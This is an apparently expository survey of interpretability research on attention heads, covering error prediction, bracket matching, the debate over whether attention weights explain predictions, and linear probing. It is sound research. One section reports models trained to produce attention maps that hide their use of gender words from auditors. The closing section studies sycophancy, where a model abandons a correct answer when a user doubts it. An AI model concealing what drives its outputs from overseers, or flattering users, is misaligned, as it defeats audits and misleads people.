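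Part of this difference may arise because they chose heads that were consistently active on correctly answered prompts. Their intervention is better evidence. They took the heads' average activation on successful prompts, scaled it up and put it into failed prompts, which repaired some of the failures.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from attention alone whether Java completions by StarCoder2, a family of code models, were correct. They tested ten kinds of completion and collected 10,000 examples of each, half of them right and half wrong. They treated every head's attention map as an image, grouped similar images from the same head, and trained a classifier on the group labels. The classifier had one feature per head, which meant 720 features for the smallest model and 1,920 for the largest.

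Guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 55–60% on several tasks, including filling in variable names and text strings. Its best result was just over 70%, for predicting whether the largest model would correctly end a line. Each classifier relied mostly on a few heads, which differed between tasks. Attention maps therefore contain some information about errors, though on most of these tasks far too little to tell which individual answers are wrong.

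Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used a much simpler measure, the spread of a head's attention:

$$\text{spread}_i = 1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

The spread is 0 when all the attention goes to one position and 0.9 when it is divided evenly among ten. For the toy head that read "not very good", it is 0.49. Ostmeier and colleagues averaged the spread over positions and heads, and predicted that more diffuse attention would accompany wrong answers. They tested this on five models and five datasets covering trivia, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. The average AUROC was 0.736, meaning a randomly chosen right answer had less diffuse attention than a randomly chosen wrong one about 74% of the time.

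A classifier trained to give each head its own weight raised the AUROC to 0.867 on new questions from the same dataset, but on other datasets it did no better than the plain average. Anyone who reports that a particular head signals errors should therefore test it on a second dataset.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports that no predictive head had the same layer and head number across three model families. This result would be expected even if all three had equivalent heads, because there is no reason for separately trained models to have the same function at the same position.

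### More brackets, fewer reliable heads

Bracket-matching lets researchers increase the difficulty one step at a time. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lines of code such as "print(str(819", which needs two closing brackets. The prompts required between one and four, and every model had a single token for each of the four answers. The researchers counted a head as right if it contributed more to the logit of the correct token than to the logits of the other three.

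The table gives each model's accuracy and the number of its heads that were right at least 70% of the time. The head counts come from the list that Rai and colleagues published.

| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100%, 5 heads | 100%, 5 heads | 49%, 2 heads | 0%, 1 head |
| GPT-2 Large | 100%, 9 heads | 100%, 8 heads | 88%, 2 heads | 0%, 7 heads |
| Llama2-7b | 100%, 11 heads | 100%, 5 heads | 100%, 2 heads | 1%, 4 heads |
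| Pythia-6.9b | 100%, 18 heads | 100%, 7 heads | 100%, 4 heads | 83%, 2 heads |

Rai and colleagues observe that the number of accurate heads falls as the task gets harder, in line with the models' performance. This holds for GPT-2 Small and Pythia, but not for GPT-2 Large, which has two accurate heads for three brackets and gets 88% right, yet has seven for four brackets and gets none right. Llama2 shows the same mismatch between the number of accurate heads and performance.

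One likely reason is that most of these heads are accurate for only one number of brackets. A head that always favours the four-bracket token would score 100% on four brackets and 0% on everything else, so it would count as accurate without matching any brackets. Heads that are accurate for several numbers of brackets are rare, but they are much better evidence of bracket matching. The clearest example is L30H0 in CodeLlama-7b, which was almost always right for all four numbers of brackets, while the full model averaged 96%.

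Rai and colleagues argue that models fail because unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With four brackets, boosting five heads was enough to raise GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100%. Llama2 needed ten, and GPT-2 Small still failed with sixty. Most of the failing models therefore had the information needed for the task. However, the test prompts differed from the prompts used for ranking only in the number inside the brackets, so the experiment doesn't show that the same heads would work on varied code.

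In other tasks, errors can't always be traced to individual heads. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) located heads separately for right and wrong predictions in multi-step reasoning, and found that disabling one of the error-related heads could correct mistakes while preserving right answers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found no head responsible for sign errors in mathematics. Disabling the head that seemed to contribute most changed none of 147 wrong answers.

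Sorting errors by type also helps. *SMolLM* (2026) did this for two tiny models that write molecules as strings of characters. In the larger model, disabling one head raised bracket errors by 23 points and left two other kinds of chemical error unchanged. A single overall error rate would not have shown that the damage was specific to brackets. In the smaller model, no head had a comparable effect.

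Knowing the mechanism makes it possible to predict errors before observing any. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a small model that tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over the context. The researchers used this description to design a code comment that made the model close two brackets on a list with only one level. Correctly predicting a new failure supports an explanation more strongly than accounting for failures already observed.

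### Heads that respond to difficulty

A head may also respond to how hard a problem is, which is different from failing on hard problems. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression on a model's activations) to predict the difficulty that human annotators had assigned to mathematics problems. They measured how far each head in the last layer moved the probe's estimate on the hardest problems compared with the easiest. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10–13 responded to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones.

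Weakening the "easy" heads and strengthening the "hard" ones raised the estimate for the easiest problems from 2.7 to 3.8. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had chosen these heads for their effect on the same probe. They later repeated the test with a probe trained on separate data. In Qwen, the change that should have lowered the estimate lowered it by 0.135, but changing randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. The change that should have raised the estimate lowered it slightly. The selected heads compared better with random ones in the two other models, but for Qwen the held-out test gives no reason to think these eight heads are special.

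The probe's estimates also correlate less strongly with the human ratings after controlling for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its next token. In Qwen, the rank correlation fell from 0.846 to 0.100. In the other two models, it fell from 0.866 to 0.427 and from 0.820 to 0.291.

These lower figures may underestimate the effect. Topic and prompt length are properties of the text, so holding them fixed is reasonable. But the difficulty of a problem may cause the model's uncertainty, and holding uncertainty fixed would then remove part of the effect under study. Reporting the two kinds of control separately would show how much each lowers the figures.

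*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) includes such controls in its design. It uses head outputs to predict how people answer reasoning questions, and tests whether they add predictive power beyond word co-occurrence, question type and the text's surprisal under a small language model. A further version of the test also controls for the large model's own output.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has 200 bridging pairs and divides them by whether a head gives the antecedent a high or low signal. The numbers here are invented.

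| Distance | Head signal | Pairs | Model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | High | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Same sentence | Low | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Earlier sentence | High | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Earlier sentence | Low | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| All pairs | High | 100 | 67 | 67% |
| All pairs | Low | 100 | 38 | 38% |

Over all pairs, the model's accuracy is 29 points higher when the head's signal is high, but among pairs at the same distance the gap is only five points. Most of the head's apparent effect arises because nearby pairs are easier for the model and also produce a higher signal.

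The remaining five points could easily be chance. The 95% margin of error on the average gap within distances is about 16 points either way, so the data also don't rule out a contribution from the head. Reliably detecting a true gap of five points would take roughly 4,000 pairs.

The mismatches are the most important cases to examine. In 33 pairs, the signal is high but the model is wrong, perhaps because the head moves little information or because other components outweigh it. In another 38, the signal is low but the model is right, so it must get the answer some other way, such as through a different head or an association between the two nouns.

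### A procedure

1. Before looking at any scores, list the properties that might make a case hard, such as distance, the number of competing candidates and how closely the words are associated. Measure each from the text or with a different model.
2. Analyse the head's errors on documents that played no part in choosing it. Keep the middle cases as well as the extremes, and record the length of each input.
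3. Record separately whether the model's answer was right, and cross-tabulate this with the head's score. Remove cases where the test question itself is faulty.
4. Compare high and low scores within narrow ranges of each rival property, with a margin of error. If a range contains almost no high or almost no low scores, collect more cases before drawing a conclusion from it.
5. Give a random sample from each cell of the table to at least two readers who don't know the head's scores, and have them label the types of error. Report how often they agree.
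6. Turn the best explanation into pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. To test distance, insert a neutral sentence between "house" and "basement". To test association, keep the distance fixed and replace "basement" with a less typical part of a house. Write down the expected result before running the model.
7. If the prediction holds, disable the head on both versions of each input and check whether the model loses accuracy mainly on the cases that the head was supposed to handle.

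## Whether attention weights explain a model's prediction

People often treat attention weights as an explanation of a model's prediction. If a classifier calls a film review negative and gives most of its attention to "waste", they may conclude that "waste" is the reason. In 2019, several papers tested this inference by comparing attention with other measures of importance and by changing the weights. They started a dispute, partly about the experiments and partly about what counts as an explanation.

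### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation makes sense to people, whether or not the model works that way. A faithful explanation identifies what the model's output depended on. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) call a model interpretable only if its explanations are both. They add that the model doesn't have to be right, since an explanation that correctly identifies what led to a wrong answer is still faithful.

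Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a biography describes a surgeon or another kind of physician, and most surgeons in its training data are men. It may learn to rely on "Mr" and "Ms". A map that highlights "knee surgery" would then be plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights "Mr" would be faithful, though it might seem strange to a reader. We need human readers to judge whether a map is plausible and tests on the model to judge whether it is faithful.

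### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested faithfulness on models that were not transformers. An encoder turns the words of a text into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, a single attention layer mixes them, and a classifier reads the mixture:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $\theta$ contains the classifier's parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each $h_t$ can hold information about the whole text. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also used a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

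They argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. They used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by each measure. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The ranges in the table cover the two classes of each task.

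| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order of importance, compared with half by chance. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention in the BiLSTM agrees only weakly and inconsistently with the other measures.

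One objection is that most words in a review hardly matter, and noise in their ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace accept this possibility, but the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed considerably better than either did with attention on nearly every dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this part of the paper convincing.

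The high correlations between gradients and attention for the simple encoder arise partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. When the encoder treats words separately, the gradient at each word is then its attention weight multiplied by a factor for that word. But the encoder does seem to matter, because leave-one-out doesn't hold the weights fixed, and its correlation with attention was also higher for the simple encoder than for the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM mixes information between positions, so that each weight applies to a vector that no longer represents a single word. In that case, the low correlations show that displaying the weights over the words is misleading, but the model may still depend heavily on the vectors it attends to.

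A more basic objection is that nobody knows the right ranking. Jain and Wallace say they don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites later work which concluded that agreement between explanation methods is a sound criterion only if the correct explanation is known.

### Changing the weights after training

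Jain and Wallace also tested whether the prediction would have differed if the model had attended to other words. They kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative review, in which "waste" had a high attention weight, the median change was 0.006. For many other inputs, shuffling also hardly changed the output, even though some word had a high weight. The records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these records are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction considerably.

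Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that shuffling is uninformative if the task doesn't need attention. They trained the same BiLSTM models with equal attention weights on all words and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
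| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the last two tasks, learned attention added less than one point. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. It is fair to criticize the experiment for including tasks where attention barely helps, but the small gain also limits what users can learn from an attention map. A model produces a map even when equal weights would have worked as well, and users can't tell this from the map.

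In their best-known experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights. For each input, these had to differ as much as possible from the model's own weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many inputs, they found weights whose divergence from the model's own was close to that maximum. In the "waste" review, attending mainly to "was" gave the same prediction of 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

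Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the weights shouldn't be treated as independent of the model, because a trained component computes them from the text and the rest of the model has learned to work with that component. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each input, so they didn't show that any model would produce such weights across a dataset. They acknowledged that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention component.

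Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model produces a single number, so many sets of weights will lead to the same result. They regard attention as one of several possible explanations.

That answer is enough for someone who wants a plausible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that it is weaker for someone who wants to know what the prediction depended on. For that purpose, they consider it reasonable to require that very different weights should not all give the same prediction. But they object that Jain and Wallace tested this with weights that no model had produced.

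They also measured how much the weights vary without an adversary by training the model from eight random starting points. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely between runs, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable. This variation also means that an attention map from one training run would be poor evidence about which words the task requires, even though it might describe its own model correctly.

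### Why different weights can give the same output

Suppose a head reads three positions whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. With weights $(0, 1, 0)$, its output is 1. With weights $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, its output is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The two sets of weights fall on entirely different positions, but the head passes on the same output. Any weights of the form $(t, 1-2t, t)$, with $t$ between 0 and 0.5, give 1.

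The general case is a matter of counting equations. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weight on position $j$. The output stays the same, and the weights still sum to 1, if

$$\sum_j \Delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \Delta_j = 0$$

With $n$ positions and values of length $d_v$, there are $n$ unknowns and at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations. The weights can therefore change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the output. The toy head has $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ such direction, $(1, -2, 1)$. A head in BERT-base has values of length 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions.

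Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this result for transformers in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and showed that the weights are generally not identifiable when the text is longer than the head's dimension. The alternative weights can also be non-negative, as attention weights must be, because softmax weights are never exactly zero and so can always move slightly in any of the free directions. The possible change can be tiny when nearly all the weight is on one position. In the toy example, $(1, 0, 0)$ are the only valid weights that give an output of 0.

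Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that cancels out, and call the remainder effective attention. For both toy maps it is $(0, 0.2, 0.4)$, which again gives an output of 1. In BERT, effective attention and ordinary attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less similar as texts grew longer. Effective attention also lacked ordinary attention's large peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which fits Clark and colleagues' view that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing.

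Effective attention has drawbacks as an explanation. Its values need not sum to 1, and some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative that avoids both problems. In the toy example, effective attention also gives its largest value to the third position, even when the head's actual weights were $(0, 1, 0)$. This happens because effective attention describes what all the equivalent maps have in common, which can differ from what the head did.

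The non-uniqueness result is therefore narrow. It means that a head's weights can't be inferred from its output, and it refutes the claim that the prediction would have changed if the head had attended anywhere else. But researchers don't need to infer the weights, because they can record them. If the recorded weights were $(0, 1, 0)$, the head multiplied the first and third values by zero, even if other weights would have produced the same output.

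In a long text, the head also could not produce most of the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only alternatives that the head's own computation could produce. With the keys fixed, the weights depend on the query, which has 64 numbers in BERT-base. The weights that some query could produce therefore form a family of at most 64 dimensions, however long the text is. For a given input, the trained model computes only one query. Alternative weights are a more serious problem for explanation when an actual model produces them.

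### Zeroing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith used a test closer to the model's ordinary operation. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They rescaled because a mixture with much smaller numbers than usual might affect the classifier's decision for reasons unrelated to the missing words.

The models sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as the topic of a question or the star rating of a review. Some had one attention layer over all the words, while others had one layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences. The tests covered only the final attention layer, in models with recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders that combine only nearby words, or no encoder.

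They first compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more, and most exceptions were near-ties. In this sense, attention carries information about importance. But the effects were often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In 84–90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision of the recurrent models that attend to sentences.

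They then removed positions one at a time until the decision flipped. If attention ranks positions by importance, removing those with the highest weights first should flip the decision quickly. They compared this order with a random order and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. The attention order usually did better than the random order but worse than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was.

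For example, a model might attend to three sentences and answer "positive" if the weighted sum of their values is above zero.

| Sentence | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The sum is 0.3, so the answer is "positive". The attention order removes sentence A first because it has the highest weight, but A counts against the answer, so the sum rises to 1.6. Removing B next leaves only C, and the answer is still "positive". In this example, the gradient with respect to a weight is the sentence's value, so the gradient order removes B first. The sum falls to −0.43, and the decision flips after one removal. The attention order does badly because a weight shows how much the model takes from a position but not which way that position pushes the answer.

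Repetition in the text can also explain why decisions stayed the same after so many removals. If several sentences show that a question is about sport, removing one can leave the decision unchanged even if the model used it. Serrano and Smith mention this possibility, but still found the results surprising for models that attend to ten or fewer sentences.

The number of words they had to remove before the decision changed also depended on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder and attention over words, they often had to remove a very large share. With a convolutional encoder they had to remove fewer, and without any encoder far fewer. Without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. A recurrent encoder evidently spreads evidence from a few words over many positions, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's explanation of their low correlations.

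### Models trained to produce different weights

To answer the objection that no model would produce the adversarial weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one that did. Their adversary learned to copy an ordinary model's predictions while moving its attention as far from that model's as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the adversary's attention differ from the original model's. On all four remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries about as accurate as the original models, with an average divergence in attention above 0.4. However, Jain and Wallace's search, which treated each input separately, had exaggerated how far the weights could move for a given change in the predictions.

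Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the attention weights were informative. They trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and gave it a fixed set of attention weights for each text. If the weights pick out informative words, this network should do well. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
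| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than equal weights on every task, and better than weights the simple network learned itself. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights worked much worse, except on the anaemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversary's weights are not equally good explanations.

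This test shows that the weights are useful to a different network, but not that the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. On IMDb, the adversary that supplied the weights was as accurate as the original model, with an F1 of 0.905, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. The positions it attended to were of little use to the simple network, so a map of attention over the words would be a poor explanation of the adversary's predictions, at least.

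Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, turned this possibility into a practical concern. They trained models to pay little attention to chosen words while still using them. Their penalty was

$$-\lambda \log(1 - \text{total attention on the chosen words})$$

which grows as attention to those words grows. In one task, models classified biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had selected the data so that gender helped, and the penalty applied to words such as "Ms". The table gives results with and without the penalty, at $\lambda = 0.1$. For BERT, the attention figure refers to the head that attended most to the gender words.

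| Model | Attention to gender words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy without gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and attention | 51.4% → 4.6% | 96.3% → 96.2% | 93.8% |
| BiLSTM | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 97.2% → 97.1% | 95.0% |

Attention to the gender words nearly vanished, but the models kept the accuracy those words provided. However, in another task, the models had to judge the sentiment of a review followed by an irrelevant sentence. When the penalty covered the whole review, the two simpler models lost a good deal of accuracy, but BERT did not.

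Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the simpler models could use words while giving them little attention. They trained the models on a task where the label depended entirely on gender pronouns, then set the attention on those pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, because its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of the model with no encoder fell to about 50%. It had learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, so even a tiny attention weight passed on a lot of information. Multiplying each weight by the size of the vector it applies to would reveal the use of large vectors but not the copying.

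The manipulated maps also misled people. Three graduate students saw 50 biographies with highlighting from each kind of model and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They said yes for 66% of the ordinary maps and none of the manipulated ones. For trustworthiness, they rated the ordinary maps 3.00 out of 4, the manipulated maps 2.67, and maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary 1.00. This last group often highlighted one uninformative word. With only three participants, the exact figures mean little, but these readers clearly found the manipulated maps plausible even though the maps were unfaithful.

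These weights came from actual models, so the objection to Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights doesn't apply to them. Pruthi and colleagues didn't show that ordinary training leads to the same result. Their experiment is most relevant to an auditor who receives a model from someone with a reason to hide how it works.

### What carries over to transformers

Most of this evidence comes from older model designs. Jain and Wallace drew their main conclusions from BiLSTMs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only BiLSTMs on two-class tasks. Serrano and Smith tested neither multi-head attention nor self-attention. Pruthi and colleagues did test BERT, but they blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so that only the classification token could attend to both.

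Attention weights are also hard to interpret because the vector at each position mixes information from several tokens. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, the original token usually remains the largest single contributor to the vector at its position, but its share falls with depth. Attention in early layers is therefore easier to interpret in terms of words than attention in late layers.

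A transformer also has many more routes from a word to the answer than the 2019 models, which passed all the information through one weighted sum. Its prediction can stay the same when one head's weights change, because other components supply the same information. This redundancy is also a problem for experiments that remove whole heads.

Lopardo and colleagues worked out what attention leaves out in the simplest relevant case, a classifier with one layer of several heads. For a single head, let $w$ be the classifier's weights, $q$ the query of the classification token and $r$ the head's mixture of values. The gradient of the output with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ is

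$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\, W_V w + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\big((v_t - r)\, w\big)\, W_K q^{\top}$$

The first term is the effect of changing the token's value. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the token receives, which matters only if its value affects the output differently from the mixture. Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, so attention and gradients will correlate to some extent in such a model. But both also depend on $w$ and the value matrix, which a map of the attention weights doesn't show.

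They derived a similar result for LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the changes in output. For a long text in which each word occurs once, a word's LIME score is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t)\, w$$

where the primes mark the attention weight and value of the placeholder at the same position. If $v_t w = 0$, the word's attention has no influence on this score, however large it is. The score can also be negative, while an attention weight can't. In a restaurant-style review, for instance, a map would highlight "delicious" and "cold" in the same colour even if they pushed the answer in opposite directions.

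Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend gradients and LIME over attention. Their model has no feed-forward layers, and they warn that the results may not hold for deeper networks. The formulas also support a more moderate view of attention, since the attention weight appears in every term. In a one-layer model, a researcher can calculate exactly what the attention map leaves out.

### Newer tests on language models

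In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model retain earlier context. They changed attention to these tokens by adding a constant to their scores before the softmax, in all heads and layers of four text-generating models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16–24%.

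Dangal and Shakya report no significant improvement in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing, and that function tokens matter through the information in their vectors.

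The experiment is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. It confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while much of the null result concerns longer distances. The paper also reports the effects in points of "degradation", which it formally defines only as a fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear how the models' behaviour was scored. And applying the same change to every head doesn't test whether any particular head needs its attention. The average effect could be zero even if the change helped a few heads and disrupted others.

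The paper's results contradict another of its arguments. Dangal and Shakya tested whether models could recall a name when other names competed with it. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name first in 84% of trials and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what the fall in attention would lead one to expect. But attention fell by about 82% in OPT and 90% in Llama, so the model whose attention fell less also recalled the name more often. This comparison of two models doesn't establish a link between attention and recall, but it isn't evidence against one either.

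In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when an open model can explain a closed one that outsiders can't inspect. One of their tests used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each sentence, they recorded how much attention it received, averaged over heads, and how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changed when they deleted it. They compared pairs of models using $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's figures that the other's account for.

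| Comparison among five open models | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Attention in one model with attention in another | 0.904 |
| Effect of deletion in one model with effect in another | 0.399 |
| Attention in one model with effect of deletion in another | 0.005 |

The models attended to much the same sentences but differed in which sentences changed their answers. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models can share attention patterns while differing in causal structure. Similar attention maps are therefore weak evidence that two models solve a task in the same way, and an open model's map is a poor substitute for testing a closed model.

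The figure of 0.005 probably understates how well attention predicts the effect of deleting a sentence. That effect can be positive or negative, because a deletion can push the answer towards "yes" or "no", but attention weights are never negative. If the two directions were equally common, attention could predict the size of every effect perfectly and still have an $r^2$ near zero. The way the heads are combined also matters, since attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, was almost unrelated to the simple average. All these figures pool the heads, so they don't show whether the attention of one specialized head would predict anything.

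### What each side can still claim

Critics can still argue that an attention map alone doesn't show why a model gave its answer. The weights leave out the value vectors and all computation after the head, and the vector at a position may hold information from other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarially trained models and Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated models also show that accurate models can produce misleading maps. Showing that a prediction depended on a word therefore requires changing something and observing the effect on the prediction.

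The defenders can claim that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary. These weights helped a simpler network on all four of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tasks, and the highest weight usually had more effect than a random one in Serrano and Smith's tasks. The adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for single inputs don't show that the model's own weights are wrong. An attention map can also be useful as a plausible explanation, but showing this requires evidence from readers, which neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter collected.

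Later summaries don't always report these positions accurately. In their survey, Kadem and Zheng credit Serrano and Smith with finding weak correlations between attention and gradient measures of importance, but that was Jain and Wallace's result. Serrano and Smith used gradients to choose the order of removal. They also don't report the "catastrophic failures" that Kadem and Zheng say sometimes followed the removal of low-attention tokens.

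Kadem and Zheng also say that Wiegreffe and Pinter resolved the dispute by separating plausibility from faithfulness and arguing that causal intervention is necessary. Wiegreffe and Pinter discuss the distinction, but they take it from earlier work, and Serrano and Smith had already drawn it. Wiegreffe and Pinter never say that causal intervention is necessary. They recommend the uniform baseline, the comparison across seeds, the frozen-weight test and the trained adversary, and conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants.

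## Reading what a head holds and what it writes

Several methods take into account a head's output, not just its attention weights. They measure different properties, so they often rank different heads highest.

### Training a probe on one head

To find out whether a head holds a cue in readable form, a researcher can train a linear probe on its output. The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, records the head's output $h$ at a chosen position, and fits a logistic regression:

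$$p(y = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $y$ is the label, such as whether the sentence contains a negation, and training sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$. Accuracy on new inputs measures how well a flat boundary separates the two groups of outputs. Accuracy on the training inputs is much less informative, because a linear probe on a head with 128 dimensions can usually separate 129 examples perfectly even when their labels are random.

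Some researchers record a head's output before it is multiplied by the output matrix ($r$ in the earlier formulas), and others record it after ($h = rW_O$). The choice makes little difference to a linear probe, because any weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ is also a weighted sum of the numbers in $r$.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) probed every head of two small models for sycophancy, which they define as giving up a right answer when the user politely doubts it. In Gemma-3-4B, probes were highly accurate on only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Probes on whole layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the feed-forward layers.

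They then tested whether the probes' directions affect the model's behaviour. They added a multiple of $w$ to the activations to push them away from sycophancy, and measured how often the model's answer was correct after the user's challenge.

| Change to the activations | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 53.6 | 49.3 |
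| Probe direction, feed-forward layers | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 46.9 | 39.0 |

The feed-forward probe was almost perfectly accurate, but in Gemma its direction made the answers slightly worse. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the information the way the probe does.

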